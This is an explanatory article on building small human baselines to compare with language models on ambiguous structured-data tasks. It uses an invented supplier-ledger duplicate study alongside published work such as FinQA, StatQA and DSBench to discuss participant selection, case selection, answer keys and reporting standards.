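# Small human baselines for language models on ambiguous structured data

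## What a small human baseline is and what it is for

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same cases that researchers use to test an AI model. Researchers collect one because a model's score means little by itself. If a language model gets 80% of a test right, the test may have been trivial, or so hard that most professionals would fail it. *Best Practice* (2026) is a guide for independent testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It recommends using human scores to tell whether 10% is a strong result or a poor one, and says the baseline should itself be statistically robust.

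Many human baselines consist of only a handful of people and a few dozen cases, because skilled people's time is expensive. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge in AI models, lists noisy estimates from small samples as a common fault of human baselines. It requires developers to report how many people took part and what qualified them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) calls for people and the AI system to get the same instructions, response format and access to tools.

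These baselines concern structured data, which is data organized in fields, rows and columns, such as tables, ledgers, databases and record lists. Suppose a firm buys from several thousand suppliers and suspects that its ledger lists some of them twice. Someone has to compare two records and decide whether they name the same company. A case is one such question, put to both people and the model. A judgement is one person's answer to one case, so five people who each answer 40 cases produce 200 judgements. The answer key is the set of answers treated as correct when scoring people and the model.

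In this kind of study, the answer key usually has to come from people as well. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that nobody would need to label anything if the truth about every item were already known. Researchers therefore use stand-ins for the truth. "Gold labels" often come from experts, and "silver labels" from a majority of ordinary labellers. The paper warns against treating agreement as proof of correctness, since several people can misread an instruction in the same way.

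A specialist has trained in and practised the task itself. For the supplier ledger, that might be someone who has spent years merging company records. A non-specialist analyst can read the data and knows the field's basic terms but does not do this task professionally, such as a junior accountant who knows what a company registration number is. Published studies often use the word "expert" without making this distinction. *Human-Centered Exploration of Table Unionability* (Klimenkova, Marimuthu and Shraga, 2026) uses it for students who judged whether pairs of tables belonged together. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, the "experts" were 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks.

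### Hard cases and ambiguous cases

A hard case has a right answer that many people miss. In an ambiguous case, informed people can defend different answers because the data or the question leaves something open. The invented records below show the difference. In these records, a state register gives each company a registration number, which the company keeps when it changes its name.

| Kind of case | Record A | Record B | Do both name the same company? |
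|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Tarn Valves Ltd, Leeds, no. 5521 | Orrin Flow Systems Ltd, Hull, no. 5521 | Yes. The company moved and took a new name; the number gives it away. |
| Ambiguous, because of the question | Calloway Freight Ltd, no. 7310 | Calloway Freight North Ltd, no. 2284, owned by no. 7310 | No, if "company" means the legal entity. Yes, if it means the whole group. |
| Ambiguous, because of the data | Dunmore Joinery, York, number blank | Dunmore Joinery Ltd, York, no. 6047 | Probably, but the missing number could show otherwise. |

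Many people would call Tarn and Orrin different companies because they look at the names, but they will change their answer once they see the matching numbers. People who said "yes" on Calloway need not change theirs until the firm explains what it wants the list for. The legal entity matters if the firm wants to avoid paying one invoice twice, while the group matters if it wants to know how much it depends on one owner.

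Some hard cases in real records have a clear answer. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who share a name, a country and a sanctions programme. A rule-based matching program in daily use gave the pair a score of 0.98, close to the maximum, but the men have different identity numbers and different fathers.

Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, use "What is the average summer temperature in Copenhagen?" as an example of an ambiguous question. To answer it, an analyst must choose which years to include, which months count as summer, and whether to use the mean or the median. Two competent analysts can make sensible choices and still get different numbers. Gomm and colleagues examined 15 collections of questions about tables and found that only a small fraction of the questions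 had a single checkable reading, although the collections accept only one intended answer for each.

Harvey and colleagues use "ambiguity" only for gaps in the instructions and "impossibility" for data too limited to determine the answer. The distinction helps with repairs because Calloway needs a better question and Dunmore needs another field. In both cases, a key with one answer marks a defensible answer as wrong.

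Looking for disagreement between labellers identifies ambiguous cases only roughly. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human labellers of texts. It called a text clear if two people agreed on it and ambiguous if they did not, then compared each model with a third person. In the more reliable of the studies it examined, average agreement was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. The paper interprets this as a sign that much of the disagreement comes from the texts or the labelling rules, which is plausible. But two people can also disagree on a case that is hard rather than ambiguous, when one spots the registration number and the other overlooks it, and counting votes does not distinguish that disagreement from the Calloway kind.

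### Four purposes

A researcher may want a human baseline to show that people can do the task, to gauge its difficulty, to find out whether a model could replace a certain kind of worker, or to estimate the best attainable score. These purposes require different participants, and a baseline built for one purpose can mislead readers who use it for another.

A few able and patient volunteers are enough to show that people can do a task, if they succeed at it. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examines human scores of this type in tests where models answer questions about pictures. For V\*, a test that turns on small details in large images, the published human score was 98.95%. Kang and colleagues' own participants reached at most 60.6% on a sample of 96 questions with two options each, but they saw the images at a fixed size, and some details may have been too small to make out.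 Kang and colleagues do not fault the original figure, which its makers meant only as evidence that the task was solvable. It becomes a problem when someone subtracts a model's score from it. Reports often leave out the information that would warn readers about this. Of 101 reports on such tests, 52 gave no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people behind it.

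Judging how hard a task is for people requires a sample that resembles the population of interest and is large enough to show how much people vary. Burnell and colleagues, who want to place AI systems on the whole range of human ability, propose testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and reporting what percentage of them a system outscores. This has the merit of treating human performance as a range. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) warns that human baselines can otherwise give the impression of one standard or average human capability. A sample of all adults would be an odd choice for supplier records, since most adults will never see one. A range of people who handle ledgers would be more informative.

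If a baseline is meant to show whether a model could replace people, it needs to test the people who do the job now or would otherwise get it. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) examined whether a model could do the work of student assistants, using the task of deciding whether "they" in a sentence refers to one person or several. Students at the researchers' own institution got 80.8% right, online workers got 69.0%, and online workers who described themselves as experts in English got 68.5%. A model that got 75% would score higher than both online groups but lower than the students it would replace. The researchers concluded that the online workers were probably not a suitable control group.

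Two formal tests check whether a model can replace human annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) uses at least three people and 50 to 100 items. It leaves out each person in turn and checks whether the model or that person agrees better with the rest. The model gets a small allowance because it is cheaper, and it must win against at least half of the people. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces one human answer per item with the model's and checks whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a set margin. Across 20 datasets, models passed in only 95 of 201 pairings of model and dataset, even with the best prompt for each, and the result depended mainly on the task. Both tests measure agreement with people, so a model that repeats the workers' shared mistakes will pass easily, which may be acceptable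 to a firm that only wants the same work done more cheaply.

Measuring the best attainable human score requires either specialists with time and good tools or the pooled answers of many people. *TasteVal* takes the first approach. It paid each recruit to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, had at least two people attempt every task, and used the best attempt as the baseline. *TyDi QA* (2020), a test of question answering in 11 languages, reports that combining the answers of 25 people in an earlier test raised the estimate of human performance by around 15 points. *TyDi QA* could not afford to do this in 11 languages, so it scored one person against two others and called the result pessimistic. Even a pooled score is not a ceiling. Each of the 20 models that Kang and colleagues tested correctly answered between 32 and 71 of 960 questions that the human majority got wrong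 under the most favourable viewing conditions.

### Forty pairs of supplier records

A researcher draws 40 pairs of records from the invented firm's ledger and asks whether both records in each pair name the same company. The model is right on 32 pairs, or 80%. Five non-specialist analysts answer the same 40 and are right on 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30, a mean of 26, or 65%. The analysts' majority answer on each pair is right for 31 of the 40.

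Totals hide which pairs each party got right. A paired comparison, which goes case by case, shows more. Here is the model beside the analyst who scored 26:

| | Analyst right | Analyst wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 21 | 11 | 32 |
| Model wrong | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 26 | 14 | 40 |

All these figures are invented, and they give both sides enough mistakes to compare. They don't show how well models match records today. Smith and colleagues released a real collection of this kind, in which full-time analysts had judged 175,311 pairs of companies and other organisations, along with many pairs of people and ships. GPT-4o, now an old model, agreed with the labels on 98.4% of a test sample. About a third of the whole collection consists of automatic matches, which raise every system's score. Smith and colleagues also caution that the analysts worked from incomplete evidence,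 so some of the model's apparent errors may be doubtful labels.

The accuracy gap, the model's share of correct answers minus the human share, depends on which people the model is compared with. In the invented study, the gap is 15 points (80 minus 65) against the five analysts overall, 5 points against the best of them, and 2.5 points, or a single pair, against their majority vote. None of the five is a specialist, so the gap is a poor guide to how someone who merges company records for a living would score. But if the firm would give the job to junior accountants, they may be exactly the right comparison.

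The result also depends on the answer key, so readers need to know who decided that 32 of the model's answers were right, and how many of the 40 pairs are like Calloway, where the key could as easily have gone the other way. They also need to know whether another 40 pairs from the same ledger would give a similar gap, and whether the analysts had the model's instructions and as much time as they wanted. In the picture tests of Kang and colleagues, 13 of 20 models outscored people who glimpsed each image before seeing the question, but only 6 outscored people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Finally, the analyst was right on five pairs where the model was wrong, and readers can't tell from the headline whether those mistakes would mean a duplicate Christmas card or a second payment on the same invoice.

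## Choosing the analysts

The human score on *FinQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) depended heavily on who answered. The dataset has 8,281 questions about the earnings reports of large American companies. Each requires finding the right numbers in a table or the text around it and doing a short calculation. The researchers hired two finance professionals to answer a random sample of 200 questions. They got 92.25% and 90.06% right, a mean of 91.16%. The researchers also put the sample on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Two workers answered each question, and on average they got 50.68% right.

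The best model at the time scored 65.05%. It was therefore 14 points better than "humans" and also 26 points worse.

A year later, *ConvFinQA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with questions that build on one another, as in a conversation, and found nearly the same pattern.

| Who answered | How many people | FinQA | ConvFinQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance professionals | 2 in each study, 200 sampled questions | 91.16% | 89.44% |
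| Best model at the time | | 65.05% | 68.90% |
| Crowd workers | Total unknown, 200 sampled questions | 50.68% | 46.90% |

The models' scores come from separate test sets (1,147 questions in FinQA), so people and models did not answer exactly the same questions. With gaps this wide, that probably matters less than how few people the human scores are based on. The two FinQA professionals scored within about two points of each other, which is reassuring, but a third might have scored 80%. The FinQA paper doesn't report how many crowd workers gave the 400 answers, so it could have been 400 or a dozen. The professionals agreed with each other on 92.65% of the questions, compared with only about 60% for the crowd workers.

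Neither group consists of non-specialist analysts. The professionals were specialists, and nobody asked the crowd workers whether they had ever read an earnings report. A junior accountant would presumably score between 51% and 91%, so the model's 65% could be better or worse than the accountant's score.

*A Survey of Large Language Models in Finance (FinLLMs)* (2024) reported that GPT-4 scored 69% to 76% on these tests, well above the crowd's 47%. It described GPT-4 as approaching the human experts, although the remaining gap was at least 13 points. BloombergGPT, a model built for finance, scored 43%, slightly below the crowd. Both models date from 2023, so their scores are little guide to how a current model would do. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) tested newer methods on FinQA but still took its expert and non-expert scores from the 2021 study, which had used two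 freelancers and an unknown number of crowd workers.

### A human score without the humans

A more recent comparison of models with humans uses DSBench, a test that includes 466 data-analysis tasks from competitions. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks* reports OpenAI's claim that its agent significantly outperformed humans on DSBench. According to *Walk Before You Run*, by Yuan, Ranka and colleagues, the agent got 89.9% of the data-analysis tasks right at the first attempt, against a human baseline of 64.1%.

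Neither account of the comparison describes the people tested or how they were scored, so "above the human baseline" is very weak evidence. A lead of 26 points would be remarkable over prize-winning competitors, but much less so over volunteers who had never built a financial model. Readers would also need to know whether the people did all 466 tasks or only a sample, and whether their 64.1% is an average or one person's best result. In FinQA, replacing crowd workers with professionals raised the human score by 40 points, which is more than the agent's lead on DSBench. The tests differ, so this doesn't prove that specialists would have beaten the agent.

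Yuan and colleagues have a separate worry about the 89.9%, which is that a system can reach a right answer without understanding the workbook. They asked systems to write down which tables a workbook contains and how those tables relate, using 12 of the DSBench tasks and a workbook from a vitamin D study. Systems that could read the cells still often got this structure wrong. A human score based only on final answers likewise doesn't show whether the person understood the workbook.

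### Three statisticians and three other scientists

In *Are Large Language Models Good Statisticians?*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of people and varied the help they got. Each question in their test, StatQA, comes with a description of a table's columns. One example is whether patients' sex is related to the type of chest pain they have. A correct answer names the relevant columns and every suitable statistical method, and no calculation is needed. For the chest-pain question, the correct answer is the sex and chest-pain columns and the chi-square test of independence, which checks whether two sets of categories are related. An answer scores only if it includes everything in the key and nothing else.

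Zhu and colleagues recruited three postgraduates in statistics and three in other sciences or engineering. They drew 117 cases from the 1,163 in a short version of the test. After a tutorial video, each participant worked through one block of cases unaided and then a different block with a reference sheet explaining when each method applies. The models answered the whole short version, with and without the reference sheet's information in their instructions.

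| Who answered | Without the sheet | With the sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Postgraduates in other sciences | 18.10% | 34.48% |
| Postgraduates in statistics | 23.28% | 53.45% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40.76% | 49.36% |
| GPT-4 | 47.98% | 53.22% |
| GPT-4o | 49.36% | 64.83% |

The models in the table saw one worked example in both conditions. Zhu and colleagues also trained a small open model, LLaMA-3 8B, on similar questions, and it reached 77.13% without the sheet. All of these models are now old, but the comparison is still useful because it gives four human baselines for one test, ranging from 18% to 53%. With the sheet, GPT-4 was level with the statistics students who also had it, and 30 points ahead of what those students scored without it.

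The sheet made more difference than a statistics degree. Students from other sciences who had the sheet (34%) did better than statistics students who did not (23%). Some of the improvement may come from practice, since everyone worked unaided first. The sheet may also have helped people guess which answers the key required. In one StatQA case, the question is whether two quantities have a linear relationship, and the key requires three correlation coefficients (Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's). A statistician who names only Pearson's, the usual measure of a linear relationship, gets no credit. The 23% is therefore weak evidence that statistics postgraduates can't choose a statistical method.

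People and models also made different mistakes. People's most common mistake was picking methods for the wrong kind of problem, especially by treating a question about categories as one about correlation. Even with the sheet, the statistics students got only 6 of 26 such questions right, and the other students got none. All but the oldest models seldom made this mistake. They usually chose the right family of methods but included some that didn't suit the data. For example, when asked whether the heights and weights of Pokémon vary equally, one model named four tests, two of which require normally distributed data, even though the column descriptions showed that the data were not normal. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people and models might therefore work well together, though they did not test this.

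A total from three people doesn't show whether the whole group did well or only one member did. The published percentages fit 116 answers per group in each condition, so the three members evidently split the cases, at about 39 each. With the sheet, the statistics students got 62 right in total and the other group got 40. The 62 could be split 21, 21 and 20, or it could be split 34, 15 and 13, in which case two of the three statistics students did about as well as the other group's average of 13. Because only one person in each group answered a given case in each condition, a low individual score might mean a weak student or a hard set of cases.

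Separate scores for each person would help, but they would still be limited evidence of a difference between the groups. Even if every statistics student had beaten every student from the other group, there are 20 ways to divide six people into two groups of three, so this would happen by chance one time in 20 if studying statistics made no difference. Three people are enough to show that some statistics postgraduates find the unaided test very hard and to reveal a type of mistake that a larger study should look for, but not to show what a typical statistics postgraduate would score or how widely scores vary.

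### Checking that analysts are what the study calls them

Non-specialist analysts are also often described as "domain-literate". A researcher who uses this term has to check that the analysts know the basics of the domain, such as that a company can change its name, and that they have never worked as specialists in it, for example by merging company records for a living.

A job title is the easiest check of an analyst's expertise, but a poor one. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company do a data-science task with an AI agent. They recruited five data scientists, five software engineers, five product managers and five designers, but then decided that role was "a coarse characterization" of expertise and replaced it with 28 self-ratings of experience, confidence and frequency of use in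 seven skills. By this measure, eight people were experts: all five data scientists, two product managers and one software engineer. Those two product managers had higher self-ratings than four of the five data scientists. A researcher who recruited "non-specialists" by excluding only the data scientists would have included three people with considerable expertise.

Self-ratings can also be wrong. The 28 ratings were very consistent with one another, but a person can be consistently overconfident. After the task, Ma and colleagues checked how well participants understood the work, including whether they knew that the data had no record of who had left the company. The self-rated experts averaged 51% and the others 22%, so the ratings were informative. Yet three of the eight experts scored zero. Those three had left most of the work to the AI agent, and one ran out of time before reviewing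 what it had done, so their zeros may reflect how they worked that day more than what they knew. Twenty people from one company are too few to establish how reliable self-ratings are, and Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses. A self-rating is still better than a job title, but it can't replace seeing the person do a task.

A screening test can check whether candidates understand the material. Before hiring the eleven professionals who wrote the FinQA questions, Chen and colleagues interviewed each of them with four sample report pages and asked for example questions and answers. For crowd workers, they instead required a US location and at least 3,000 approved tasks, with an approval rate of 95% or more. Those filters select people who do online tasks carefully, but they don't test whether someone can read a balance sheet.

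For the supplier ledger, a screening test might use ten clear pairs of records that are not among the 40 in the study, with a pass mark of eight. Someone who guesses "yes" or "no" at random would pass about 5% of the time. Someone who gets 70% of such pairs right in the long run would pass 38% of the time, and someone who gets 90% right would pass 93% of the time. The test would therefore exclude nearly all guessers, but it wouldn't reliably separate a fair analyst from a good one.

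Screening can also distort the baseline. If the researcher includes an ambiguous pair, such as Calloway Freight and its subsidiary, and accepts only "no", the test will favour people who think of a company as a legal entity over people who think of the whole group. The analysts may then agree with one another because the researcher selected people who share that interpretation. A high pass mark can make the analysts unrepresentative in skill. If 15 junior accountants apply and the researcher keeps the best five, their mean score describes unusually good junior accountants. The researcher should report how many people applied and how many passed.

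Practice cases help make sure that analysts understand the task before the scored cases begin. The researcher goes through a few pairs with each analyst, explains the answers and discards the scores. This catches mistakes such as counting two branches of one company as a duplicate, or not noticing that the records scroll sideways. Without practice, such mistakes would look like a lack of ability.

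To apply the upper limit on experience, it is enough to ask applicants whether they have ever matched or merged supplier or customer records as part of a job, for how long, and how recently. Someone who did this for three years before moving to payroll is a specialist, whatever their current title.

### What a report should say about them

*STREAM (ChemBio)* requires a report to give, at a minimum, the number of participants and their qualifications. If the report calls them experts, it must also give their fields and their education or relevant professional experience. For full credit, it must briefly describe how the researchers recruited them and anything likely to skew the sample, such as taking everyone from one research group.

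All this has to appear in the report itself, even if another organisation ran the baseline or published the details elsewhere. That rule would prevent the DSBench problem, in which later accounts repeat a human score without describing the people who produced it. The requirements don't depend on chemistry or biology, so they would also suit a study of ledgers. However, the standard covers only the reporting, so a baseline of two of the researcher's friends could earn full credit for its description if the report gave their qualifications and disclosed the friendship.

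For the supplier study, a few facts about the analysts would be enough. Five accounts assistants with one to four years' experience took part, and none had merged company records as part of a job. The researcher recruited them through one agency in Leeds. Fifteen people applied, nine passed a ten-pair screening test, and the first five available did the study.

### Whether to use non-specialists at all

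The best reason to use non-specialists is that a firm would otherwise give the work to them. A more common reason is convenience, since students and online participants, such as those in Klimenkova and colleagues' study of table pairs, are easier to find than people who do a task for a living. Cost is a weaker reason than it looks, at least when the cases are short. Chen and colleagues paid professionals and crowd workers the same $2 per FinQA question, so 400 answers from either group cost about $800, excluding any fees and recruiting time.

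Specialists also don't guarantee a high baseline. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people and models predict the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts who had not written the questions were right about 20% of the time, and the models 14% to 26%. But the experts could tell which of their predictions to trust. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models stayed near 20% throughout. That difference would matter to a researcher who wants to know whether a model can replace an expert's judgement, and a baseline of only non-specialists would have missed it.

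The main objection to using non-specialists is that they may be a poor baseline even after training. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had 24 linguistics undergraduates classify sentences from TED talks by the kind of opinion expressed. The students practised for a semester, with homework and pair work, but still did not reach high agreement with one another. The models did best when compared with one senior linguist's labels. The students may therefore have been unreliable, and the models closer to a specialist's reading. But the students had little chance to discuss their disagreements, most or all were not native English speakers, and the linguist's labels are one person's opinion on a very subjective task. With a second linguist, the study could have shown whether specialists agree with each other more than the students did.

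Weak participants also make a model look stronger than it is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that an artificially low human baseline can lead developers to overstate a model's risk. In an ordinary firm, the more likely harm is that a manager gives work to a model because it beat five people who had never done that work.

Researchers can still use non-specialists, provided that the claim is about them. "The model outscored five accounts assistants" is a fair result, but readers told that "the model outscored humans" may imagine more skilled people. If at all possible, the researcher should also ask two specialists to do the same cases, as Chen and colleagues did. In the ledger study, that would mean 80 more judgements. Suppose the specialists got 36 and 37 of the 40 pairs right. The model's 32 would then be better than the best of the five analysts, who got 30, but worse than both specialists. A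 firm deciding how to clean up its ledger would have a much better idea of how much accuracy it would lose by not using a specialist.

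## Choosing the cases and giving people and model the same task

After recruiting five accounts assistants, the researcher needs 40 pairs of supplier records, and the assistants and the model will judge whether each pair is a duplicate. Drawing the pairs at random from the whole ledger would be useless. A ledger of 3,000 suppliers has about 4.5 million possible pairs, of which perhaps 200 are duplicates. Forty random pairs would almost certainly include no duplicates, so anyone who answered "no" every time would score 100%.

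The researcher can instead draw from a shorter list, such as the pairs that a simple matching rule flags. A rule that flags only similar names would miss Tarn Valves and Orrin Flow Systems, one company under two names, so the study would lose some of its hardest cases. If a broader rule flags any pair with a similar name, the same address or the same registration number, and this gives 1,000 pairs, 100 of them duplicates, a random sample of 40 would contain about four duplicates. The results would apply to the 1,000 flagged pairs, which are probably the ones the firm wants checked.

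There are other ways to pick 40 cases, and most can give one side an advantage.

| How the researcher picks cases | Who gains | Where the result applies |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list | Neither side | The whole list |
| Equal numbers of "yes" and "no" | Whoever is better at the rarer answer | Each answer separately, or the whole list after reweighting |
| Cases on which people disagreed | The model, if the same people are the baseline | Cases that divide people like them |
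| Cases on which models disagreed | The analysts, if the tested model was one of those models | Cases that divide models like them |
| Cases that a model got wrong | The analysts, if that model or a close relative takes the test | That model's failures |

Four duplicates are too few to show whether anyone can recognise one, so a researcher may want to use equal numbers of duplicates and non-duplicates. But overall accuracy on that balanced set can reverse the result. Suppose the model is right on 95% of non-duplicates and 60% of duplicates, and an analyst is right on 80% and 90%. On 20 pairs of each kind, the analyst gets 34 right and the model 31. On the full list, where only a tenth of the pairs are duplicates, the model would be right 91.5% of the time and the analyst 81%. The researcher can avoid this by reporting accuracy separately for each kind, or by weighting duplicates at 10% and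 non-duplicates at 90% in the total.

### Cases that someone has already got wrong

In the invented study, the model got 8 of the 40 pairs wrong, and the analyst who scored 26 got 5 of those 8 right. The analyst would score 63% and the model 0% if the test included only the model's failures, while the model would score 79% and the analyst 0% if it included only the analyst's 14 failures.

If a study picks yes-or-no questions on which two people disagreed, and each question has one right answer, those two people will average 50% accuracy on them, however good they are. This is because exactly one of them is right each time. Models that split evenly on a question also average 50% on it.

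The effect is also large when the researcher only discards easy cases. Suppose two screeners (people or models) each get 80 of 100 cases right, and their errors are independent, so a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely. Both are right on 64 cases (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64), each alone is right on another 16, and both miss 4. The researcher discards the 64 and keeps the 36 that at least one screener missed. Each screener is right on 16 of those 36, or 44%. A newcomer of equal ability still gets 80% of them right, because the screeners' misses don't make a case harder for the newcomer. If the model was a screener and the analysts were newcomers, the analysts would look 36 points better than an equally good model.

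Errors are seldom independent in practice, because some pairs are harder for everyone. The newcomer is therefore more likely to miss a case that the screeners also missed, which narrows the difference. The table shows by how much when everyone gets 80% of the original 100 cases right.

| How errors fall | Cases kept | Each screener's score | Newcomer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 36 | 44% | 80% |
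| Everyone gets 60 cases right and has an even chance on each of the other 40 | 30 | 33% | 50% |
| Everyone misses the same 20 cases | 20 | 0% | 0% |

When the kept cases are hard for both the screener and the newcomer, the comparison between them is fairer, but everyone scores far lower than they would on ordinary cases.

Real tests show both effects. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeatedly removed the questions that were easy for one model, then tested 18 language models, all now old, on the rest. On MNLI, a test of how the meanings of two sentences relate, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Since every model's score fell so far, much of the difficulty was evidently shared. But models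 usually dropped several places in the ranking, and never rose, when the filter used the same underlying model. Screening questions with one model can therefore put closely related models at a disadvantage.

The filtered tests also contained more questions on which the original human labellers had disagreed. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether those questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

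A milder form of selection also lowers scores. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of what a sentence reveals about its speaker, such as whether the speaker is a parent. The test has about two cases where a model disagreed with the existing labels for every case where the model agreed. The models tested scored substantially higher on the larger set from which these cases came.

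### Cases on which models disagree

Running several models on a thousand pairs costs little, so their disagreements are a convenient way to find interesting cases. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses them to decide where experts should spend their time, but cautions that its measure of disagreement doesn't show that any label or prediction is wrong. Picking cases this way can also change the mix of answers. In the accounting dataset from *IFRS Compliance Verification* (Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues, 2026), "complied" was the answer to 10.3% of the cases on which models disagreed, compared with 4.4% of all cases.

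*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* provides the best evidence about what kind of cases these are. The researchers took 100 random texts from each of 14 political-science studies and asked models a yes-or-no question about each text, such as whether a speech at the United Nations treats climate change as a security threat. They measured disagreement as 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models that answer "yes". The measure is 0 when all the models agree, 0.42 when they split seven to three, and 0.5 when they split evenly. From each study's 100 texts, the researchers selected the 10 with the most agreement among ten models and the 10 with the least.

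They gave these 20 texts to 165 American crowd workers, each of whom did one study's set. They also recruited five specialists, all with doctorates and relevant expertise, for two of the 14 tasks. Three political science PhD students, who also wrote the paper, had already labelled everything. For the two tasks the specialists did, the table shows how often two members of the same group gave the same answer.

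| Group | Texts on which models agreed most | Texts on which models agreed least |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 93% | 60% |
| PhD students | 93% | 60% |
| Language models | 99% | 57% |
| Crowd workers | 60% | 66% |

The drop in agreement among the models follows largely from how the researchers chose the texts. The specialists had no part in that choice, so their drop from 93% to 60% is evidence that these texts are harder to classify. Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, so 60% is poor. But the figures come from only five specialists and 20 texts for each level of model agreement, so the true drop could be considerably smaller or larger.

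The crowd workers did not follow this pattern in the two tasks, because they agreed with one another so rarely on the clear texts that their agreement could not fall much further. Across all 14 tasks, though, their disagreement rose from 0.24 to 0.38 on the same 0-to-0.5 scale. They also agreed with the PhD students less than the models did. On Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the crowd workers averaged 0.20 and the models 0.33, and the models were closer to the students in 11 of the 14 tasks. Both averages would probably be higher on a random sample, since the models disagreed with one another on half of these texts.

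All of this material is text, so the findings may not all hold for tables. The arithmetic of screening applies to any kind of case. The finding about specialists probably carries over to pairs that depend on a definition, such as Calloway Freight and its subsidiary, where a specialist can't determine what the firm means by "company" any better than a model can. It is less likely to carry over when one field determines the answer. Models might disagree about Tarn and Orrin because some of them miss the matching number, while every specialist says "yes". Someone therefore has to check which kind each contested pair is.

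The 10-and-10 design also leaves out the middle 80 texts, so the average score on the 20 is not an estimate of the score on all 100. The same limitation applies to tables. The design is good for studying how people differ on clear and contested cases, but not for measuring how often they are right in ordinary work.

### Sorting the cases before the test

Researchers who take their cases from existing collections of questions about tables will get a mix of clear and unclear questions. Gomm and colleagues sampled 500 questions from each of 15 collections and found some with a single reading, some that left choices open, and some that nobody could resolve, such as "What is the average temperature?", which doesn't give a place. They counted a question as unambiguous only if it made clear what the user wanted to know, which calculation to use, and which things, period and place it covered. Many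 questions specified the calculation but not the data.

A model sorted the questions, and a data-science expert then reviewed its labels for 148 of them. The expert agreed with the model's labels on whether a question was unambiguous about 95% of the time, but correcting existing labels makes it easy to leave a doubtful one unchanged. Gomm and colleagues also judged the questions as if the system had to find the right table among a vast number. A question that omits the year is unclear in that setting, but clear if the analyst has a single table that covers only 2023. A study that supplies the table would probably find more usable questions in the same collections.

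*ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition from database research that helps sort the cases. It counts the valid database queries that would answer a question, treating queries as different only if their results can differ. A question is ambiguous if there are two or more, unanswerable if there are none, and answerable if there is exactly one, even if that query is hard to write. In a university database, "List recent courses" is ambiguous because "recent" could cover different periods. A request for the engineering department's administrative staff is unanswerable if the database has no information about staff.

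A report needs to state its definitions because researchers classify ambiguous questions differently. *Query Carefully* (2025) treats them as one type of unanswerable question. *SCARE* (2025), which covers hospital records, separates ambiguous questions from unanswerable ones. It also distinguishes between one-word questions such as "Weight?", vague words such as "long", and unclear references such as "that".

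Two people who will not take the test, preferably specialists, can review the supplier ledger's candidate pairs separately. For each pair, they list every answer they can defend and the field or definition that supports it. If they can defend only "yes" or only "no", the pair is answerable. If they can defend both, it is ambiguous. If they can defend neither, it is unanswerable, as when one record contains only an internal code. When their lists differ, they discuss the pair, and if each can still defend an answer, it counts as ambiguous.

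Researchers should also check whether the readings lead to different answers. Sullutrone and colleagues dropped supposedly ambiguous questions when both readings returned the same result. Reading "company" as the legal entity or as the whole group gives different answers for Calloway Freight, but the same answer for two unrelated firms.

The researcher can't tell by reading an answerable pair whether it is hard, because that depends on how well people do on it. A few people from outside the study could try the pairs first. The researcher could also label pairs by a feature visible in advance, such as different names with the same number. Defining the hard pairs by the five analysts' mistakes would bring back the screening problem, with the analysts as the screeners.

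Leaving the sorting to a model would be risky, because the ten models that Sullutrone and colleagues tested classed about half of the ambiguous questions as answerable. A model might still usefully suggest second readings that the two people missed.

The researcher can then calculate accuracy on the answerable pairs and report the ambiguous ones separately. Dropping the ambiguous pairs would give a cleaner score, but that score would no longer describe the firm's full list. If a fifth of the flagged pairs are like Calloway, someone will have to deal with them, and the firm will want to know whether the model identifies them as ambiguous.

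### Giving both sides the same task

Even with a fair set of cases, the comparison can be unfair if people and the model are given different tasks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires reports to state any differences between the human test and the AI test, but removing them is better.

The written instructions are the easiest part to equalise. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the three PhD students used the same rules as the models and did not discuss difficult texts or look anything up. Discussion could have given them a shared interpretation that the models did not have. But the students also had no training, so they probably agreed less than a practised team would have. The ledger study can keep its practice session if the researcher also puts the practice pairs, with their answers and explanations, in the model's instructions. If an analyst asks whether a branch counts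 as a separate company, the answer should go to everyone, including the model.

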